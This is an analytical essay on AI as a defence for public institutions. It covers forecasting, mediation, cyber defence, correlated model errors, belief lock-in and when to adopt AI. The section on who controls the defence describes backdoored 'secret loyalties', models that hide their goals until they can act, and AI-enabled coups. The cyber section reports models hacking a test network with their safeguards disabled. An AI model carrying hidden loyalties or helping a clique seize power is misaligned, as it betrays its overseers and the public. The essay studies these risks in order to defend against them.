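Oddly, an assistant with bad instructions helped about as much as one with good instructions. One question produced some extreme answers, and leaving it out raises the gains to 41 per cent with good instructions and 29 per cent with bad ones. Schoenegger and colleagues found this only in a later exploratory analysis, so it is a reason for another trial rather than a firm result. People may also have benefited simply from discussing the question with an assistant.

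A more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes what the institution does. If the benefits agency can hire extra assessors for 2 million, and a shortage of assessors would cost it 5 million, it should hire them whenever the chance of a shortage is above 40 per cent. If a better forecast raises the estimate from 30 to 50 per cent, the agency should now hire the assessors, which saves it half a million on average. Raising the estimate from 50 to 70 per cent saves nothing, because the agency should have hired them anyway.

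The director may still ignore the forecast, because the 2 million comes out of this year's budget and the shortage would arrive after the next election. AI can't change that incentive, but a public record might make the forecast more awkward to ignore. If the forecaster's last 100 predictions and their results are on the agency's website, a director who dismisses the next one has to give parliament a reason.

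### Weighing evidence and checking sources

A health ministry that wants to know whether a treatment works may have to go through thousands of studies. An AI system can read the abstracts, pick out the relevant studies and put their results in a table, which a panel of doctors uses to write the guidance. The most dangerous mistake is leaving out a relevant study, because the panel never sees that study.

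Spot checks can easily miss relevant studies that the system has wrongly rejected. If the system reads 5,000 abstracts and rejects 4,500, including five relevant ones, a librarian who rereads a random tenth of the rejected abstracts has only a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. A better test would be to collect 50 studies that specialists already know to be relevant and see how many the system keeps. But the specialists may know the famous studies better than the obscure ones, which the system is more likely to miss.

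AI could also track how reliable people and organisations have been. Forethought suggests systems that check facts or rate how truthful other AI systems are. For example, a ministry could have an AI search ten years of advice from its consultants for predictions and compare them with what happened. If one consultant gave each of ten events an 80 per cent chance and eight occurred, her Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, would be 0.16. A consultant who was certain that all ten would occur would have a higher score of 0.20 because he was overconfident.

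Once people know they are being scored, some will try to raise their scores by predicting only the obvious. A dishonest source could also be accurate about small matters for years and then lie about an important one. The ministry would have to compare consultants on the same questions and keep checking their most important claims directly.

### Helping people agree

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 people. Each member of a small group wrote their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several statements that the whole group might support, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

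In one comparison, people preferred the AI's statement to one written by a member of the group on its behalf 56 per cent of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together during the discussion. The successful statements gave weight to minority objections as well as the majority view. A later trial with a representative sample of the British public had similar results.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study doesn't show that AI is better than a professional mediator. The participants also had little at stake, because their statement didn't bind anyone. People who agree on a paragraph about taxes in an experiment may still reject a decision that raises their own taxes. A losing side may accept a decision because its members took part and heard the other side's reasons, and a good summary can't replace that.

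AI could let many more people take part in public debate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook, identifies one problem as the advantage that debate gives to people who already know the right vocabulary. AI can explain official language to the others and help them turn their experience into an argument. Pournaras and colleagues also see a tension between making deliberation larger and keeping it authentic. If 8,000 claimants comment on the benefits agency's new form, AI can help each of them describe a particular problem, but if it also supplies the complaints, the agency may mostly receive the model's criticisms instead of the claimants' own.

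### Negotiating and verifying without revealing secrets

Negotiators often hide the worst terms they would accept, so they can miss a deal that would suit both sides. Forethought proposes AI tools that take confidential information from each side and look for an agreement. For instance, a ministry might be willing to pay up to 60 million for a building, and its owner to accept as little as 50 million. Each tells only the AI its limit, and the AI proposes 55 million.

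Such a tool can give away the secret if people use it repeatedly. Suppose the owner's limit is between 0 and 100 million and the ministry may ask whether an offer is high enough. Each yes or no halves the range, so after seven questions the ministry knows the limit to within 1 million. The tool would have to restrict the number of questions. Both sides might also lie to it about their limits to get a better price, as they do to each other.

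Forethought makes a similar proposal for treaties. Countries may refuse an arms agreement because they fear others will cheat, and refuse inspections because inspectors might learn military secrets. An AI inspector could examine the site and report only whether the country is complying. Within a country, it could check whether an intelligence agency has searched its database for journalists, without revealing the agency's other searches to anyone.

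These ideas are untested. Both countries would have to trust the same software and the computer it runs on, and each would need to prevent the other from tampering with them. Mistakes are also likely over time. If the inspector accuses an innocent country in 1 per cent of inspections, the chance of at least one false accusation in 20 inspections is 18 per cent. A false accusation would be hard to resolve because the accused country can't see the evidence without breaking the secrecy that made the inspection acceptable. People may therefore have to investigate further before anyone acts on the verdict, and the treaty would need to specify who they are and what they may see.

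### From a better tool to a stronger institution

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, makes the broadest official case for using AI as a defence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe resilience as the ability to resist a shock, keep essential services going during it, recover afterwards and adapt. They expect AI to help detect cyberattacks and fake images, give early warning of disease outbreaks and respond to disasters. AI might also strengthen public administration, for example by making government more transparent or taking on work when officials can't keep up.

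Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that measures to build resilience against AI risks are effective, and they note that many are at an early stage. They also think institutions will invest too little in these measures, because each one pays for its own while the benefits of a safer society are spread across everyone.

Forethought argues more urgently that tools to protect against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, should arrive before the dangers themselves. Market demand will produce many of these tools eventually, but people can speed up particular ones by collecting training data, designing tests, reserving computing power or preparing institutions to use them. Anyone can start without waiting for a general agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology may need one. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30 per cent of people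 working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up these tools.

If this argument is right, a tool could arrive earlier, but an institution may still take a long time to use it. A three-month lead over attackers does little for a hospital that needs 491 days to install a patch. Forethought recommends preparing key institutions to adopt new tools quickly, but experience with open-source software suggests that they also need people who can act on the results. The Atlantic Council thinks efforts to secure open-source software purely by finding and reporting flaws are "likely to fail" if they ignore the projects' ability to respond.

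For example, if the benefits agency has 200 good fraud leads a year and enough investigators for 300, it pursues all 200. An AI system that finds 2,000 good leads raises investigations only to 300. After that, the agency gains more from hiring another investigator than from buying a better model. If investigators spend half their time ruling out false alarms, they pursue only 150 cases, fewer than the 200 they pursued without AI.

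It is often easier to give an institution the means to uncover wrongdoing than to make it willing to act. If a minister's friend is behind the invented claims, the AI may find them and send the report to the minister. A country could reduce this danger by also sending the report to an independent auditor and to parliament. Someone there would still have to pursue it, and a parliament that always protects the minister would probably keep doing so even with better evidence.

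Better tools can sometimes make people more willing to act. Officials may stop inventing claims if they think an audit will catch 60 per cent of them instead of 3 per cent, provided those who are caught lose their jobs. People outside an institution can also put pressure on it. A claimant with an AI adviser could find the rule the agency broke and write a competent appeal, which few people can do now without a lawyer. But if the adviser raises the number of appeals from 500 to 2,000 a week and the tribunal can hear only 600, most claimants will wait much longer for a decision. The tribunal would need more judges, or the agency would have to make fewer mistakes.

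### The same tools could help people collude

Tools that help people cooperate may also help them conspire. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could let small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. It is particularly worried about tools for making binding commitments, because people could use them to make credible threats, or humanity could commit itself to a choice before it understands enough to choose well. Bengio and colleagues raise the related problem that systems that help a government understand large amounts of data can also be used for surveillance and social control.

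Whether a coordination tool favours conspirators depends partly on what had been stopping them. Suppose five building companies could each gain 100,000 by agreeing to overcharge the benefits agency, while 10,000 claimants each lose 50 because of an unfair rule. If organising takes effort worth 200 per member, the companies will organise and the claimants won't. If AI reduces this to 20, the claimants each gain 30 by organising, while the companies are hardly better off. Easier communication therefore helps the large, scattered group more.

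But the companies have two problems more serious than communication. Each can make more money by secretly undercutting the others, and any of them may go to the police. An AI would solve the first problem if it inspected every company's bid and told the others only whether that company had kept to the agreement. The same ability makes an AI arms inspector attractive. Private verification is therefore more dangerous when misused than translation or summaries.

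One reply is to selectively speed up the tools that large groups need most. Forethought's approach allows this because it is about particular applications rather than AI in general. Being selective works less well once a tool exists, because a company can use a treaty inspector's software for purposes its developers didn't intend. Another reply is that defenders get better tools too. A competition authority could search every bid from the last ten years for suspicious patterns, such as losing bids that are always 5 per cent above the winner's. But careful conspirators would then vary their bids, perhaps with the help of AI.

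Some people also argue that cheap AI will prevent small groups from getting too far ahead, which might be true if the most capable systems are widely available. But if more computing power gives better results, a rich clique may coordinate better than a citizens' group using the same model, because it can buy more. Public bodies can at least make collusion harder on their own side. For example, the agency could require any AI that negotiates for it to keep a complete log for the auditor. This would make it riskier for an official to join the companies' scheme, though the companies would keep no such log.

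## When the defence is itself a dependence

An AI system that protects an institution well can make the institution less able to do without AI. In Lambiotte's model, people could return to unaided work if they relearned it fast enough, because an expert's work kept its value. But the unaided work of security analysts and fraud investigators loses value when their opponents get better tools.

Suppose the benefits agency's security analysts, working unaided, stop 90 per cent of intrusions in time, while an AI system stops 70 per cent. The agency would be better off going back to its analysts. Then criminals start using AI to attack faster and more often. The analysts are as skilled as ever but now stop only 40 per cent, while the AI system stops 65 per cent, so switching it off would be a mistake. More training for the analysts would do little to change this, and the agency can't make the criminals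 give up their AI.

AI is the better defence once attackers have it too, so the agency isn't locked in to something worse. But using it makes the agency dependent on AI, and on suppliers who keep their models up to date. The agency could perhaps use a claims system from 2026 for ten years, but a security system that old would face attackers with AI from 2036.

### How quickly attackers' tools are improving

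The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack. It estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which means tasks would be nearly six times as long after a year, instead of nearly three times. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. They completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure their limits.

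AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. The hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

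The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal systems too easily. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

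Human defenders might still have stopped these attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If that attack began at 6 pm, it would be over before midnight, and analysts who work office hours would find out the next morning. A night shift would have several hours to notice it. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, which a ministry can afford and a small hospital perhaps can't. But the time available is shrinking. The median run fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and another speedup by the same factor would bring it down to about five and a half hours.

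Criminals may not have to wait long for similar tools. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack has already disabled some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, a real benefits agency, for days. Engadget doesn't explain what the AI did, so this is weak evidence of what such attacks can do.

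Much of the NCSC's advice doesn't require AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists steps such as disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. An institution can therefore reduce its need for an AI defence by giving attackers less to attack. But the NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours. That would be very hard without AI, especially in health care, where patches now take more than a year on average.

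Attackers don't put the same pressure on every check. An appeals tribunal has no opponent whose tools improve each year, although it may receive more appeals if claimants use AI to write them. It can probably go back to working without AI if its judges keep their skills and its caseload stays manageable.

### Three checks with one blind spot

An institution that has to use AI for defence will want more than one system, in case one makes a mistake. How much the extra systems help depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose the benefits agency has 500 frauds a year and uses three AI checks that each miss 10 per cent of them. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss 0.1 per cent of frauds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is one every two years on average.

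Now suppose that all three checks miss the same 5 per cent of frauds, perhaps because none of them recognises a new kind of forged medical letter. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall, so its test results don't change. But about 5 per cent of frauds, or 25 a year, now get past all three.

| Number of checks | Frauds missed a year, independent checks | Frauds missed a year, shared blind spot |
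|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 25 |

The third and fourth checks add almost nothing if they share a blind spot with the others. A much cruder check can help more if it works differently. For example, a simple program that looks for bank accounts shared by several claimants might miss 30 per cent of all frauds. If its misses are unrelated to the blind spot, adding it to the three AI checks would cut missed frauds from 25 to 7 or 8.

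The blind spot may grow beyond 5 per cent as fraudsters learn which forged letters get through. If half of all frauds come to use such letters, the three checks will miss about 250 frauds a year. The previous year's test results would not predict this increase.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Buying models from several companies may protect an institution from shared blind spots less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different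 companies. An institution that buys the three best models may therefore find that they tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes nine models from seven companies amounted to when they judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli divided the number of models by 1 plus the average correlation of their errors times the number of other models. With an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise the total above 2.6.

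When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected for independent models. Using only the best model from each of the seven companies lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9.

Other measurements give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models provided only about two votes' worth of independent evidence on whether an answer was right.

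Part of this overlap may come from bad tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. In some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. These studies used language puzzles and exam questions, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for fraud detection or auditing. Kohli notes that the overlap could differ in tasks such as reviewing code.

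An institution can at least choose models that make different mistakes. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with weaker ones that made different mistakes. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors were noticeably more varied. The benefits agency could do something similar with its own past cases. It would need to record which frauds each system missed, because a supplier's overall detection rate doesn't show whether two systems miss the same ones.

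Shared errors can also harm the people whom institutions judge. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable. But if an agency, a tribunal and an ombudsman each use a different model to help them decide, and all turn down the same claimant, she could easily believe that she had three independent hearings when she had little more than one.

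### When people and AI learn from each other

People can come to share an AI system's mistakes, and so stop being an independent check on it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. The paper uses "lock-in" for beliefs that become dominant and hard to change, not for arrangements that are hard to leave.

In the model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of back-pain claims that are genuine. Each person keeps gathering their own evidence. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result to them. People treat this report as an independent opinion, although it already contains their earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their new estimates, and the same evidence is counted again.

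Two numbers describe the trust between them. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. If N is the number of people plus the one AI system, the group becomes fixed on a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI system, the threshold is reached when each side gives the other's confidence a weight of 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 is 1. Suppose each person starts with one unit of confidence. The AI takes a tenth of a unit from each person, which makes ten units, and each person takes a tenth of that back, which is the one unit they started with. Above the threshold, they get back more than they started with, so confidence grows exponentially. Real evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so after a while it hardly changes anyone's mind.

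The threshold looks worryingly low, but the model doesn't predict how wrong the group will be. If the true share of genuine claims is 60 per cent, a group stuck at 59 per cent also has a false belief, but the agency could tolerate that error. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so a large group doesn't automatically exceed the threshold.

They also simulated the process with 100 AI agents standing in for people. Each agent held an opinion on a political or social question from an online debating forum, consulted an AI authority that had read all the agents' opinions, and then updated its own. On all four questions, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. This shows the feedback can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. The simulation is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust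 the authority, and the agents never met any new facts.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the variety of ideas fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, variety turned downward at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops. The data also don't show anyone becoming fixed on a false belief, since less varied ideas aren't necessarily false.

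An institution could still use the model to identify what to change. Suppose the benefits agency regularly retrains its AI on the decisions of its 120 assessors, and both weights are 0.2. The product is 120 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4.8, well above the threshold. If the agency cut the weight on assessors' decisions to 0.04, the product would fall to 0.96, just below the threshold, even if the assessors trusted the AI as much as before. It could do this by training the system mainly on appeals that judges had decided without AI. But if the judges used the same system, their decisions would become part of the loop too.

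### Who controls the defence

The shared blind spots so far have been accidental, but someone could also create one on purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that highly capable AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Soldiers and officials can refuse to help, as Kulveit and colleagues also noted, but AI systems doing their jobs wouldn't refuse if their developers had made them obey one person.

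This could begin without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry, and the robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have its AI workforce build one into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to the models they helped develop. Forethought points out that researchers have already built models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A third danger is that a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack the army's systems.

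All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most of it also assumes that armies and governments have handed a lot of work over to AI. Smaller abuses would require much less. A minister who controlled the only fraud detection system could set it to ignore a friend's company. If auditors no longer looked for fraud themselves, that one change might be enough to hide any fraud there.

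Forethought recommends, among other things, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. How much this helps depends on what the systems do. Suppose each provider has a 2 per cent chance, independently of the others, of having planted a secret loyalty to the minister in its system. If three providers' systems audit the minister's spending and any of them can alert parliament, the minister escapes only if all three are secretly loyal to the minister, and the chance of that is one in 125,000.

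If the same three providers each supply a third of an army's robots, the chance that at least one has planted a secret loyalty is 5.9 per cent, nearly three times the risk with a single provider. A third of an army could be enough for a coup, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. The other two-thirds would therefore have to be able and willing to stop the disloyal third.

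Three contracts also do not guarantee three independent providers. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public explanation for this, and a customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing. The kind of independence a customer needs also depends on the danger.

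| Danger | Several providers help if |
|---|---|
| A provider fails or withdraws | the others already have approval and don't rely on the same data centre |
| All the systems make the same mistake | tests on the institution's own cases show that they miss different things |
| A provider plants a secret loyalty | no provider trains, writes or tests the others' models |
| A leader demands obedience | no one person can change the instructions of all the systems |

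The Pentagon's move to several models offers little protection against a leader who can give all the suppliers the same instruction.

### People fail together too

Human checks aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the same sentences were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided. Colleagues in one office may be less independent than strangers, since they share the same training and answer to the same manager. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials and courts applied the same harsh reading of the law for years.

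Zero Energy is a more recent example. AISI built the network with a specialist security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to Diario TI, the NCSC found no complete route to the target, and AISI's own review missed the router mistake that the models then used to reach internal servers. AI models have also helped AISI's staff find and fix a flaw in its own cloud system that would have let attackers impersonate users.

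People can be captured too. Officials take bribes, and soldiers have joined coups. An auditor may keep quiet to protect her job, a pressure that an AI system doesn't face. An AI system is also easier to test, because the agency can give it the same 1,000 invented frauds before and after an update, whereas a human investigator would soon recognise them. Such tests are good at finding accidental blind spots but may miss a secret loyalty, because a model could behave well until a particular name appeared in a file. By contrast, a human conspiracy usually has to involve many people, any of whom may talk.

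### When does adding AI improve a defence?

An AI check improves a defence if it catches enough of the frauds people miss to more than make up for the ones they stop catching because they rely on it. It can do this without being perfect, or even better than the people already doing the work. Suppose the agency's investigators catch 400 of the 500 frauds each year, but become less careful after the AI arrives and catch only 320. The table compares an AI system whose mistakes differ from theirs with one whose mistakes are similar.

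| Frauds caught a year | AI with different mistakes | AI with similar mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| By investigators | 320 | 320 |
| By the AI alone | 130 | 70 |
| Total | 450 | 390 |

If the mistakes are similar, the agency catches ten fewer frauds than it did before adding the check. It could learn which case applies by planting known frauds and recording who catches each one. Some of these should come from people whose job is to fool the system, because past cases won't reveal a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. The gain also depends on keeping false alarms low enough for investigators to follow up the real ones, and on preventing anyone the system might expose from changing it alone.

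Even with the better system, the agency is worse off than before it bought the system whenever the AI stops working. It catches 450 frauds a year with the AI and only 320 without it, which is 80 fewer than before. Over a year, the agency still catches more fraud than it used to if the AI is running at least 62 per cent of the time, which any serious supplier could promise. That assumes outages happen at random. Criminals who can shut the system down will commit their frauds while it is off, so the agency also needs a fallback for those outages.

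## Adopting early or waiting

An institution is freest to choose before it adopts an AI system, when it also knows least about the consequences. The benefits agency could easily turn down a claims system today, but it has no record of the mistakes the system would make with its files. After ten years it would have that record, but it might have too few assessors left to act on it.

The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

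Collingridge thought people could choose sensibly without knowing the harms in advance. He advised them to compare the cost of correcting each possible mistake, and to prefer options with low fixed costs if they couldn't make that comparison. He also saw advantages in many small units over a few large ones. Ten regional claims systems would probably cost more to run than one national system, but a region could replace a bad one without stopping payments elsewhere.

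*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Governments did eventually make polluters clean up car emissions, even though millions of dirty cars were already on the roads. They were helped by scientists, who often understood how pollutants do harm even when the technology was new. The article argues that risks are likely to be harder to control where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Both apply to AI in a benefits agency, where the loss of skill depends on how assessors use the system. Fixing the problem also takes time, and the assessors may leave before anyone acts.

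### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land that could not be restored afterwards. They showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing such a decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

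Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to companies. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, because the company avoids a loss if the price falls. It should still build now if the factory costs less than $642, or if the choice is between now and never.

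The benefits agency can reason in the same way. Suppose an AI system has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 a year to it and a 40 per cent chance of doing net harm of 12 a year. The agency is planning for ten years and will learn which is the case after one. Ignoring interest, if it adopts now and cannot reverse the decision, it will either gain 100 or lose 120, which is worth 12 on average. If it waits a year and adopts only if the news is good, it has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 90 over the remaining nine years, which is worth 54 on average.

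Waiting is therefore worth 42 more than adopting early. It gives up the first year's expected benefit of 1.2, but avoiding a 40 per cent chance of nine bad years is worth 43.2. Arrow and Fisher's measure is 43.2, the value of the information alone, while Pindyck's method gives 42 because it also subtracts the lost year's benefit. Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two measures are formally equivalent, though here they differ by that year's benefit.

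Suppose the agency can leave after a year by paying an exit cost, C. It still gains 100 if the system is good. If the system is bad, it loses 12 in the first year and then pays C. Adopting now is worth 55.2 − 0.4C, as long as C is less than the 108 the agency would lose by staying for nine more bad years.

| Choice | Expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, free exit | 55.2 |
| Adopt now, exit costs 3 | 54 |
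| Adopt now, exit costs 60 | 31.2 |
| Adopt now, no exit | 12 |
| Wait a year, then adopt if the news is good | 54 |

If the chance that the system is good is 60 per cent, adopting now beats waiting only if leaving costs less than 3, which is under a third of one good year's benefit. At 80 per cent, that limit rises to 28. If leaving were impossible, adopting now would beat waiting only if the agency were more than 92 per cent sure that the system was good.

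The longer the agency needs to learn the truth, the more it loses by waiting. The highest acceptable exit cost rises by 3 for each year of learning, so it is 9 if learning takes three years. But the exit cost itself also rises the longer the agency uses AI, because its assessors lose practice and retire. If it rises by more than 3 a year, slower learning doesn't strengthen the case for early adoption.

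### When only use can teach

In the example so far, the agency learns the truth whether or not it uses AI. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this independent learning. Biologists, for instance, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. With dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil under the seabed.

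If the agency can learn only from its own use of AI, it learns nothing by waiting. A year later the odds are still 60 to 40, and the agency has one year fewer to benefit. With no exit, adopting a year late is worth 10.8 instead of 12. With an exit, the delay reduces the value of adopting by 6, whatever the exit cost. Adopting now is therefore always better than waiting.

Most institutions are probably somewhere in between. The agency can learn from a neighbouring region how often a system misreads medical reports, but not how carefully its own assessors will check the drafts. It could run a pilot to find out how carefully they do.

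Suppose it would cost the agency 60 to stop using AI after adopting it everywhere, and the agency first tries the system on 5 per cent of its claims. If the exit cost is proportional to the share of claims, ending the pilot costs 3. The pilot brings in almost nothing in its first year, but the agency then adopts the system everywhere only if it is good.

| Choice | If waiting reveals the truth | If only use reveals it |
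|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 54 | 25.2 |
| Pilot on 5 per cent of claims | 52.9 | 52.9 |

A pilot is nearly as good as waiting if the agency would have learned the truth without one, and far better if it wouldn't. The agency could spend up to about 21 on the pilot and still do better than by adopting everywhere at once. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar result for companies: a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari works at a venture capital firm and presents a model, not evidence from real pilots.

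The table assumes that a small pilot reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the best amount of early development depends on how much is needed before people learn anything. The agency's pilot would cover 31,200 claims a year. If the system makes a disastrous mistake in one claim in 10,000, the pilot will probably include only about three such mistakes a year, and the assessors may not notice them. Fraudsters may also ignore a system that handles one claim in 20, then study it once it handles every claim.

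Some harms take time to appear, however large the pilot is. A one-year trial could measure the system's accuracy quite well, but it would provide little evidence of how well assessors can work without the system after five years of using it.

### When a pilot stops being reversible

A pilot keeps the choice open only if the agency could still do the work without AI. The agency has 480 assessors, and without AI it would need 24 of them for the 600 claims a week in the pilot. With AI it needs only six, so 18 are free for other work. If those 18 stay at the agency, ending the pilot is easy. But suppose the director expects the pilot to succeed and stops hiring for a year. About 20 assessors retire in that time, so the agency would be short of staff if it ended the pilot, even though AI had handled only one claim in 20.

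Collingridge described another way to lose the option of going back, which he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built more power stations, people used the extra supply, and the growth seemed to prove the planners right. Faster decisions could increase benefit claims in a similar way. If AI spreads through the agency and quick answers raise the number of claims from 12,000 to 15,000 a week, the agency could not go back even if it had kept all 480 of its original assessors, because they could no longer keep up.

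A pilot can also go on too long. In Lambiotte's model, a temporary advantage leaves people relying on AI if it lasts longer than their skill takes to erode. Extending a pilot by a year may therefore be a bigger decision than starting it, though it will probably get less attention.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose that a regulator control this kind of growth by limiting how far use can expand in each period and revising the limit as evidence comes in. For example, Parliament might allow AI to handle 5 per cent of claims in the first year, and 15 per cent in the second if an audit finds no serious problems. The agency could always expand more slowly than the limit allows. Their model includes both learning by waiting and learning by doing, while earlier models included only one or the other.

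Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the user has learned or how far the user's interests differ from society's. The user could be a minister who will get the credit for savings and leave office before the problems appear. But their model assumes that use never falls once it has grown. If an institution can easily stop using AI, a strict limit may give up benefits for little extra safety.

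### Reasons to move early

The calculation changes if an institution needs AI for its defence. Suppose attacks in the first year would cost the agency 20, and the AI system would prevent them whether or not it later proved worth keeping. This lowers the value of waiting from 54 to 34, so adopting now is better as long as leaving costs less than 53.

Institutions also need time to prepare. If the agency takes a year to approve and install a defence, and criminals will have better tools in nine months, the agency will be exposed for three months even if it starts today. If it waits for the first attack, it will be exposed for a year.

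In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader argument for acting early. They think AI could soon speed up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in less than a decade. Some dangers may then arrive before the AI that could help with them. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, and would then control the more capable systems that came later.

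They also argue that some opportunities close early. Countries are already setting rules on autonomous weapons, and such rules can last. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. New institutions can take years to negotiate, and people need time to learn. Rivals may also find it easier to agree before they know who will win the AI race. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources that advanced AI brings to a one-in-five chance of getting everything, but the winner has no reason to share once the race is over.

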